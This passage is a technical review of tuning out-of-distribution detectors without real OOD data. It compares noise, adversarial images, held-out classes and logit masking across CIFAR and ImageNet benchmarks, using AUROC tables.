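On CIFAR-10 with M = 2, for example, one network might learn every class except cats and trucks, and another every class except ships and deer. Averaging over many such networks makes the settings depend less on any one pair of excluded classes. The extra networks are used only to choose the settings, so the original classifier and its accuracy stay the same.

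Holding out too few classes leaves tuning images that cover little of the range of possible OOD images, but holding out too many makes the new networks differ too much from the original. Mondal and colleagues tried holding out 1 to 5 classes on CIFAR-10, 5 to 40 on CIFAR-100, 10 to 40 on ImageNet-200 and 50 to 300 on ImageNet.

### Results by number of settings

Mondal and colleagues compared the three kinds of tuning data on five setups: ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2 for ImageNet. Their version of VRA is VRA+, and their version of ASH is ASH-B. These are average AUROCs over the five setups:

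| Method | Settings | Noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ASH | 1 | 83.0% | 84.1% | 83.7% |
| k-NN | 1 | 80.7% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| VRA | 3 | 78.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| PLF | 7 | 79.9% | 82.0% | 84.9% |

The choice of tuning data matters most for VRA and PLF, which have the most settings. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, VRA scored 71.8% after tuning on noise, 85.7% with adversarial images and 86.2% with held-out classes. The noise result also varied more between the three networks, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with 0.6 for held-out classes. On the same test, ReAct scored between 85.5% and 86.4% depending on the tuning data, and ASH between 74.2% and 77.0%.

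Even a detector with a single setting can do worse when that setting is tuned on noise. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, k-NN averaged 71.4% after tuning on noise and 82.6% with either of the other two tuning sets. ReAct lost about four points on CIFAR-100 when tuned on noise instead of held-out classes.

One likely reason for the failures is that noise is too easy to detect. If many combinations of settings separate it from ID images almost perfectly, the AUROC on the tuning set is little help in choosing between them. Detectors with more settings have more combinations that can pass this test but still fail on real images.

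The range of the search may also matter. Xu and colleagues also tuned VRA+ on noise, but it reached 96.9% on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet-101, above the energy score's 94.6%. They searched for an added constant no higher than 0.7, while Mondal and colleagues searched up to 5. The narrower range may explain the better result, though the networks and test sets also differed. If so, a narrow range partly substitutes for OOD data, but choosing it requires knowing roughly where good values lie.

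Held-out classes are clearly the best of the three for PLF, though by less than Mondal and colleagues' text suggests. They write that PLF did best with held-out classes on all five test sets for the ImageNet ResNet-50, but in their table noise did better on two of them, Textures and OpenImage-O.

A user could also skip the tuning and use the plain energy score. On OpenOOD, it averages 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on ImageNet-200, slightly more than PLF with held-out classes (89.3% and 87.1%). PLF is ahead by 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 points on the ImageNet ResNet-50.

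### Comparison with tuning on real OOD data

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with tuning on OpenOOD's own sets. These are the AUROCs for the ImageNet ResNet-50:

| Method | Near-OOD, OpenOOD tuning | Near-OOD, held-out classes | Far-OOD, OpenOOD tuning | Far-OOD, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 78.2% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
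| VRA | 77.8% | 75.3% | 94.9% | 91.9% |
| PLF | 76.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% | 91.9% |

They call the results generally comparable. This is fair for ReAct and ASH, but less so for VRA and PLF on far-OOD data. PLF's far-OOD AUROC falls from 95.3% to 91.9%, so the share of pairs it ranks wrongly rises from 4.7% to 8.1%. On ImageNet-200, its AUROC falls by a similar amount, from 93.2% to 90.0%.

In these tests, the losses remove the advantage that VRA and PLF get from their extra settings. When the settings are chosen with OpenOOD's tuning sets, which contain real OOD images, VRA and PLF both average 87.3% over OpenOOD's four main setups, one point above ReAct. When they are chosen with held-out classes, ReAct and VRA both average 86.1% and PLF 85.9%.

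The comparison may overstate the benefit of OpenOOD's tuning sets, because they come from the same collections as some of the test data. The ImageNet tuning set comes from a far-OOD collection, and using held-out classes instead makes PLF score 3.4 points lower on far-OOD data but 1.3 points higher on near-OOD data. The CIFAR-10 tuning set comes from a near-OOD collection, and there PLF loses more on near-OOD data (3.0 points) than on far-OOD data (2.0 points). Both results are consistent with OpenOOD's tuning helping most on images like those in the tuning set.

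Tuning on real OOD data can work worse than tuning without it. In Mondal and Sundaramoorthi's experiment with radio transmitters, PLF tuned on the unknown transmitter's signals from one day did far worse on the other day's signals than PLF tuned without OOD data.

### Do held-out classes represent far-OOD data?

Mondal and colleagues argue that held-out classes are hard cases, because their images come from the same source as the training data. A detector that can separate them from ID images should then also recognise images that differ more. Their ImageNet ResNet-50 results only partly support this:

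| Method | Tuning data | SSB-hard (near-OOD) | Textures (far-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRA | noise | 64.4% | 96.0% |
| VRA | held-out classes | 70.7% | 92.8% |
| PLF | noise | 64.5% | 95.4% |
| PLF | held-out classes | 73.8% | 90.3% |

Tuning on held-out classes works much better on SSB-hard, but tuning on noise works better on Textures, so settings that suit hard cases are not always the best for easy ones. This agrees with the theory behind PLF. Mondal and colleagues found that the best shaping function changes with the distribution of OOD features. A tuning set that combined held-out classes with noise might cover more kinds of OOD data than either alone.

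Zhang and colleagues similarly think that benchmarks which split one dataset into known and unknown classes are less representative of real use, partly because they contain fewer classes. These splits are still well suited to studying near-OOD detection, because the two groups differ in class but hardly at all in style.

The method for choosing M has the same weakness as the one for choosing a noise level, because it compares AUROCs from tasks of different difficulty. On ImageNet-200, it selected 10 held-out classes for both PLF and ASH, which gave each rule its lowest test average of the four options. PLF reached 87.1%, compared with 88.0% for 30 classes, and ASH reached 88.4% instead of 89.3%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, PLF's average ranged from 85.1% to 87.3% depending on M, and the chosen value gave 86.4%. These losses are small, but as large as many of the differences between published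 methods.

### The cost of retraining

Trying every value of M took 50 training runs on CIFAR-10, 80 on CIFAR-100, 12 on ImageNet-200 and 30 on ImageNet. Mondal and colleagues report about 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation with Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. That time is very unlikely to include training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch, which would take one of these cards more than a day. They acknowledge that the method would require a lot of computation for transformers, language models and tasks such as segmentation, which labels every pixel.

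The tests covered only convolutional networks, all with rectified features. It is unknown whether using held-out classes would give good settings for a ViT or a Swin transformer, where ASH and VRA fail most badly.

Retraining also requires the original training data and method, and many users who download a finished network have neither. Approximating the method may not be enough, since Krumpl and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways can respond very differently to the same shaping rule.

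### Masking a class instead of retraining

In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) imitate an unknown class without training another network. They take a labelled ID image and set the logit of its true class to minus infinity, so that only the wrong classes remain. They treat the original image as ID and the masked copy as OOD.

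They use these pairs to tune FOLD, a detector that measures how sharply the energy score curves as the features change. FOLD first divides the features by their length raised to a power α. The automatic version, AUTOFOLD, chooses the α that best separates the originals from their masked copies.

Park and colleagues describe the performance of automatic tuning as comparable to that of FOLD with a fixed α. When FOLD is used alone, automatic tuning lowers the average AUROC over OpenOOD's four main setups from 87.2% to 86.2%. When FOLD is combined with ReAct, automatic tuning makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but it lowers AUROC from 82.2% to 79.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 88.0% to 83.9% on ImageNet.

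*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also creates artificial OOD data from ID data to choose its detector's setting. This gave a value close to the one found using real OOD datasets, but the test was relatively easy because the detector has only one setting.

Masking takes much less compute than retraining, but it is less suitable for tuning a shaping rule. It changes only the logits, so a masked copy has exactly the same features as the original image. Masking therefore cannot reproduce the peaks that ReAct clips or the uneven profiles that SCALE measures, but a network may produce such features when given images of a class it was not trained on.
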